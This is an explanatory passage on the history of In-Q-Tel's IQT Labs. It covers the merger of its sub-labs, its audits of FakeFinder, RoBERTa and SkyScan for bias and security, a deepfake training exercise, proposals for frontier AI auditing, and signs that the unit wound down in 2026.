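| Year to March 2017 | L. Porter directs IQT Labs, and T. Shea directs Cyber Reboot |
| September–October 2018 | G. Gaffney takes over IQT Labs, and Porter leaves the post |
| October 2019 | Lab41 is still using its own name |
| Year to March 2021 | P. Tague runs IQT Labs and In-Q-Tel's international work, and T. O'Toole directs B.Next |
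| March 2021 | CosmiQ Works is due to become part of IQT Labs |
| April 2022 | Tague's post ends |

One executive was therefore in charge of IQT Labs at least four years before CosmiQ Works lost its separate identity. For much of that time, the name probably referred to both a family of labs and the management above them.

CosmiQ Works is the only lab whose merger has a clear date. Van Etten wrote that it would "fold into IQT Labs" in March 2021, when it handed over SpaceNet. B.Next was still using its name in August 2020, and O'Toole's title suggests it lasted somewhat longer, but she is not listed among the executives in the next year's filing. IQT's company timeline gives no date for when Lab41 "ultimately becomes part of IQT Labs."

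Cyber Reboot announced in an undated notice on its GitHub page that it had "migrated to the broader IQT Labs org", which could mean only that its code had moved to another account. But in about 2022, In-Q-Tel's cyber-security investors used the same name for a series of blog posts, which Wilder introduced in *Cyber Reboot*. They are unlikely to have done so if the lab was still using it. All four names most likely lapsed between late 2019 and 2022, but the order is unclear.

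In-Q-Tel's reasons are also unclear. Van Etten wrote that IQT Labs and CosmiQ Works wanted to "focus resources on new initiatives", but he was explaining their departure from SpaceNet rather than the merger. The new initiatives may have included the AI audits that began in 2021. A merger would also have made sense because the labs already shared projects and a director. In-Q-Tel may have wanted fewer names after rebranding itself in 2020, or it may have wanted to save money, but all of these explanations are guesses.

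The tax filings can't settle the matter because they don't separate the labs from the rest of the firm. In the year to March 2017, In-Q-Tel had 171 employees and spent $108.6 million, including $41.1 million on pay and benefits, according to Siviq's *In-Q-Tel Inc*. The filing lists spending by categories such as travel and rent, not by lab. The only identifiable lab cost is the pay of the people in charge, Porter, Shea and O'Toole, who received about $1.2 million between them before benefits. Some of O'Toole's pay may have been for other work, since her official title that year was senior fellow.

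Later filings are no more helpful. In-Q-Tel had grown to 206 employees by the year to March 2025, and none of the senior executives listed by Siviq had IQT Labs in their title. The unit may still have been operating under an executive with a broader title. In a timeline for its 25th anniversary in 2024, IQT described IQT Labs as still active.

IQT Labs belongs to In-Q-Tel. It is easy to confuse with CIA Labs, a part of the CIA that the agency launched in 2020, shortly before CosmiQ Works merged into IQT Labs. CIA Labs supports research by the agency's officers in fields that include AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. MeriTalk reported that it also lets them patent their inventions publicly for the first time and keep 15% of the income, up to $150,000 a year.

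## The turn to auditing AI

In spring 2021, around the time it absorbed CosmiQ Works, IQT Labs began an AI assurance initiative to find the risks of AI tools before people relied on them. It became one of the unit's two themes. The other, which IQT Labs called "edge technology", covered sensors and small computers that collect and label data in the field. The assurance work produced three audits, each a structured examination of one AI tool or model, and later a training exercise for officials.

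### Questions without tests

US intelligence agencies already had guidance on AI. In June 2020, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them, issued the AI Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community, a long list of questions to ask about an AI system. In *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, Andrea Brennen, the deputy director of IQT Labs, pointed out that the framework gave little help with answering these questions. For example, it has a section on undesired bias but no test for bias and no threshold at which auditors should treat it as a serious risk.

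In 2021 the unit also studied how AI tools had gone wrong. It worked with BNH.AI, a Washington law firm that specialised in AI liability, to collect 169 failures from news coverage going back to 1988. In 95% of them, nobody had attacked the tool. The developers had trained it on biased data, for instance, or a user had misunderstood its results. The news media report only a fraction of failures, as Brennen and Ashley acknowledged in *What happened when we audited a deepfake detection tool called FakeFinder*, and successful attacks may go unnoticed. Even so, the collection was a good reason to look for more than security flaws.

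IQT Labs decided to develop a method by auditing real tools and publishing what it did. A small team with varied expertise examined each tool from four perspectives: ethics, bias, security and the user's experience. The team assumed that the tool had faults and could cause harm, which gave people a reason to keep looking. They also chose one specific use to consider, because how much an error matters depends on how the tool is used. A program that misses one name in twenty may be fine for indexing old newspapers but not for checking a list of suspects.

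### FakeFinder

The first audit ran from July to September 2021. Brennen, a designer, and Ryan Ashley, a software engineer with a background in cyber-security, did most of the work, with advice from BNH.AI's founders. They could not answer every question in the ethics framework in three months, so they used four of its sections.

They chose FakeFinder, a program their colleagues had built to detect deepfakes, which are videos altered or created with AI. FakeFinder runs six detectors by outside developers and shows their predictions together. Five were the top entries in a contest that Facebook launched in December 2019, which attracted more than 35,000 models. One of these five, Selimsef, links FakeFinder to CosmiQ Works. It is almost certainly the work of Selim Seferbekov, whose username matches its name. He won Facebook's contest and was also a frequent prizewinner in the SpaceNet competitions.

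For the ethics part, Brennen and Ashley imagined an intelligence analyst sorting through videos found online, who could dismiss a genuine video because of a false positive or trust a fake because of a false negative. *An "ethical matrix" for FakeFinder* describes the table they drew, with a row for each group the tool might affect and columns for autonomy, well-being and justice. They started with six groups, including the analysts, the people in the videos and the developers of the detectors. They then asked outsiders, including a media ethicist and a misinformation expert, which groups were missing, and added people who watch or make videos. Some people make deepfakes for harmless reasons, so Brennen and Ashley advised any organisation using FakeFinder to decide in advance what confidence level a prediction needed before anyone acted on it.

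The most useful finding came from the training data. Five of the detectors had been trained on videos Facebook supplied for its contest, and Brennen and Ashley concluded that every fake among them was a "face swap", with one person's face placed on another's body. Facebook had not told the contestants this. The detectors could be good at spotting face swaps and still miss other deepfakes, and FakeFinder gave users no warning of this in its instructions or on its screen. Calling FakeFinder a face-swap detector would have removed most of the problem.

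Brennen and Ashley had reason to suspect bias too, because Facebook's own researchers had reported in April 2021 that the winning detectors did worse on some groups, such as people with darker skin. BNH.AI tested two of the six, Selimsef and NTech, on a small set of videos from the contest. Brennen and Ashley explained in *Do deepfakes discriminate?* that the auditors labelled the people in the videos by apparent race and gender, which may not match how those people would describe themselves.

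One of the tests was the adverse impact ratio, which compares how often a program labels the faces in two groups as fake:

adverse impact ratio = share of the group's videos labelled fake / share of the control group's videos labelled fake.

The control groups were White people for race and men for gender. BNH.AI looked for a ratio above 0.8, following the "four-fifths rule" in US anti-discrimination law. In an invented example, the program is tested on 100 videos of White faces and 100 of South Asian faces, with half of each group fake. If it labels 50 of the White videos and 35 of the South Asian ones as fake, the ratio is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70, and the program fails.

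The ratio can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the program labels 50 out of 100 videos of East Asian faces as fake, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.

| Invented example | White faces | East Asian faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fake videos correctly labelled fake | 48 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Real videos wrongly labelled fake | 2 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| Total labelled fake | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 26% |

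The program is six and a half times as likely to label a real video as fake when it shows an East Asian face. BNH.AI's second test, differential validity, can detect this because it compares error rates across groups. The third test checked whether differences between groups were statistically significant.

The real results broadly resembled this example. Both detectors missed the four-fifths threshold only for South Asian faces, and Brennen and Ashley suspected that the data contained too few of them. The error rates were more worrying. NTech's false-positive rate for East Asian faces was 6.44 times its rate for White faces. Selimsef also made more mistakes on the other racial groups than on White people, and more on men than on women.

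A ratio of 644% doesn't show how common the mistakes were. It could mean a rise from 1% to about 6%, or from 10% to about 64%, and the second would matter far more to an analyst. The sample was also small, but the result fits what Facebook's researchers had found, and the auditors reasonably advised against using FakeFinder for real decisions until someone had corrected the bias. They thought combining six detectors might reduce the bias of any one of them, but this was unconfirmed because four were still untested.

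The auditors also found security flaws that could have let an outsider take over the system. FakeFinder's developers had meant it as a prototype, and the auditors described it as one. They worried mainly that someone would mistake it for a finished product.

### RoBERTa

IQT Labs published its next audit in December 2022. It covered RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. RoBERTa was large for its time but is tiny by 2026 standards. Developers build it into other software and can easily use it without knowing much about it. Running a similar model takes three to five lines of code, according to IQT's *Saisiyat is where it is at*.

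The team had grown from two people to six, but it had trouble getting started because RoBERTa had no particular use, so the auditors had to invent one. They imagined an analyst who wanted to list everyone named in a pile of documents, a task called named entity recognition. The model would be biased if it found English names reliably but missed Russian or Arabic ones.

IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa* describes the test. The team took 13 English-language novels, including *The Great Gatsby* and *Anne of Green Gables*, and randomly replaced the characters' names with names common in another language. The rest of the text stayed the same, so any change in the results had to come from the names. Besides widely spoken languages, the team used names from Finnish, Icelandic and Amis, a language of eastern Taiwan.

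RoBERTa did well with nearly all of them. Ricardo Calix, one of the data scientists, admitted that this was frustrating at first because the team had expected to find bias. They tested more than a dozen languages before they found a clear drop in performance, with names in Saisiyat, a language of northern Taiwan.

The team's next experiment makes it less likely that the bad result arose by chance, which is a risk when testers keep trying languages until one fails. RoBERTa seemed to recognise names partly by familiar groups of letters rather than by grammar and context. When the auditors added "son" to the Spanish name Sofía, making "Sofíason", the model recognised it more reliably. Adding letters typical of Saisiyat made recognition less reliable.

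The good results for other languages may not carry over to an analyst's work. Some of the replacement names were in Cyrillic script, and a Cyrillic word in the middle of an English novel is quite likely to be a name. An analyst's documents might be entirely in Russian, or might spell Russian names in several ways in the Latin alphabet, and the experiment tested neither case.

On security, the team found a previously unknown flaw in a common tool for working with AI models. The flaw could have exposed files meant to stay hidden. The ethics part went badly. Brennen said it was "like trying to evaluate the ethical implications of a hammer", and that the team would probably audit only complete tools from then on.

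### SkyScan and the five lessons

SkyScan, the subject of the last audit, was a complete system that IQT Labs had built itself. It photographs passing aircraft and labels the pictures automatically, using the identifying signals that many aircraft broadcast by radio. Developers can then use the pictures to train a program to recognise types of aircraft. The earlier labs had been short of labelled data, and SkyScan could produce it with little manual work. For SpaceNet 7, by comparison, five people had spent seven months drawing outlines.

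A camera near one airport will mostly photograph the airlines that fly there, so a program trained on its automatically labelled pictures may do poorly elsewhere. The auditors examined this kind of bias, the ethics of automatic labelling, and the security of the hardware and software. Their main finding, according to Ashley, Brennen and colleagues in *IQT Labs releases audit report of SkyScan*, was that physical equipment made auditing much more complicated and gave attackers more ways to attack the system. The auditors carried out ten kinds of attack themselves to judge how serious the risks were.

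By the time the team finished the audits in January 2023, it had enough material to give general advice. Most of Brennen's five lessons follow closely from the findings. FakeFinder's detectors had won prizes for accuracy but were still biased, so auditors should look at more than accuracy. The face-swap problem showed that they should also look for blind spots users can't see. From the RoBERTa audit, the team learned to examine how a model is used as well as the model itself, and to check the software around it for security flaws.

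The other lesson was to avoid "model groupthink", in which a team of similar people, often data scientists who like AI, agrees too easily that a model is fine. Brennen's evidence was that some of the SkyScan tests had needed a colleague with hardware expertise. That is a good example, but nobody had given SkyScan to a team of data scientists to see what they would miss.

### How much testing is enough

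The audits show what a few people can find in a few months, but they are a weak guide to larger systems. All three systems were modest in size, and IQT Labs had built two of them. For those two, the auditors had easy access to the developers but were judging their colleagues' work. They still published many unflattering findings. Andrew Burt of BNH.AI praised IQT Labs for welcoming criticism that his other clients often resisted, though he was a paid adviser and therefore not neutral.

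Auditors also had no agreed point at which to stop testing. The RoBERTa team found a weakness only after trying more than a dozen languages, and the world has over 7,000. If they had stopped at ten, they might have reported that the model had no serious bias.

Brennen and Ashley accepted this, telling IQT Labs' interviewer that nobody could find every risk. Brennen said the team could spend "an infinite amount of time" on an audit. They kept the work small because a company under pressure to release a product would not do it otherwise. Ashley thought half a solution that reaches half the people is better than a complete one that never leaves the lab. Brennen wanted auditors to publish their work and what they thought was wrong with it, so that others could improve on it.

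This is a sensible defence of small audits, but it doesn't help a buyer decide whether a particular audit was thorough enough. IQT Labs tried to make testing cheaper and easier to repeat. It released *daisybell*, an early-stage program that automatically tests models for bias and can also check chatbots for safety problems. In a 2023 presentation, *A Practitioner's Perspective*, Ari Chadda, a data scientist at IQT Labs, proposed an "evaluation authority", which he compared to the product-testing magazine Consumer Reports. A trusted organisation would run the same tests on many models and keep the test data secret so that developers couldn't train on it. Buyers could then compare models, but they would still have to decide what score was good enough for their purpose.

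### The deepfake exercise

IQT Labs also turned the FakeFinder findings into a role-playing exercise about what officials should do when an AI tool fails. In-Q-Tel designed it with BNH.AI (later renamed Luminos.Law) and first ran it with people from the intelligence agencies. In September 2023, the National Defense University, which teaches senior officers and officials, tried it with its students. Brennen described the result with three colleagues from the university in *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025), where the journal printed Brennen's name as "Brennan".

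For 90 minutes, the students played a team at an intelligence agency, with roles including data scientist, lawyer, senior analyst and deputy director. The agency's analysts had used a fictional version of FakeFinder to check a video that mattered in an international crisis, and someone then alleged that the AI tool was unreliable. As the students discussed how to respond, the moderator added new developments, including signs that China was about to invade Taiwan.

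Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, an Air Force intelligence officer, played the senior analyst. She tried to get time for people to check the video themselves and to ensure that any mistake would count as a failure of the tool rather than of her analysts. This put her in conflict with the student playing the data scientist. The group eventually passed the intelligence along, it turned out to be wrong, and the President's adviser in the scenario rebuked them.

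The exercise dealt with a problem the audits couldn't settle, since an analyst may know that a detector makes more mistakes on East Asian faces and still not know what to do about one video with an hour to decide. It is harder to tell how much the students learned, because the article relies on the impressions of two students who co-wrote it, and the designers had written the tool's failure into the story.

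### Auditing frontier AI in 2026

IQT Labs had worked with tools whose code was public, but the companies behind the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, keep much of the information relevant to an audit private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products. When a company did give auditors more access, it usually did so under a private contract and could influence what they examined, when they examined it and what they published.

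Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and they wanted it as a minimum for all frontier AI. The second, which they recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies, would let auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company told them. The fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

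Brundage and colleagues, like Brennen, thought that testing a model by itself was not enough. They wanted auditors to examine the whole company, including its computer security, its decision-making and the AI it uses internally. They also wanted auditors to be independent, which would rule out staff auditing their colleagues' tools, as IQT Labs had done. They argued that, because AI systems change often, an audit's conclusions should lapse once its assumptions no longer hold. Brennen and Ashley had made a narrower version of this point in 2022, when they recommended repeating bias tests for as long as a tool was in use.

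### Whether IQT Labs still exists

In September 2025, In-Q-Tel's website still described IQT Labs as an active group of engineers and data scientists that worked on parts of national security problems and published the results, much as Lab41 had. Later evidence suggests it has stopped or shrunk a great deal.

In-Q-Tel reorganised in 2026 to make fewer, larger investments in fields such as autonomous systems and military supply. The firm had begun in January to prepare people for the change. Around a dozen people left or lost their jobs, leaving about 180, according to Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026). Axios did not report which teams lost people.

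By May, IQT Labs had archived at least 21 of its 30 most recently updated projects on GitHub, which makes them read-only. They included daisybell and a program for running war games with language models, which had been updated as recently as February. SkyScan was still open. It would be odd for a busy unit to archive so many recent projects at once, but this doesn't prove that IQT Labs had closed, because developers also archive projects when they finish them.

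In-Q-Tel does not seem to have announced a closure of IQT Labs. Its chief executive described the new direction in mid-2026 without mentioning the labs (Bowsher, *Preparing America For The New Era Of Forward-Deployed Conflict*), and IQT's summary of its spring activities covers investments, podcasts and talks but no lab projects or audits. IQT Labs had probably stopped operating as a separate unit by then, although some of its staff may have continued similar work elsewhere in the firm.
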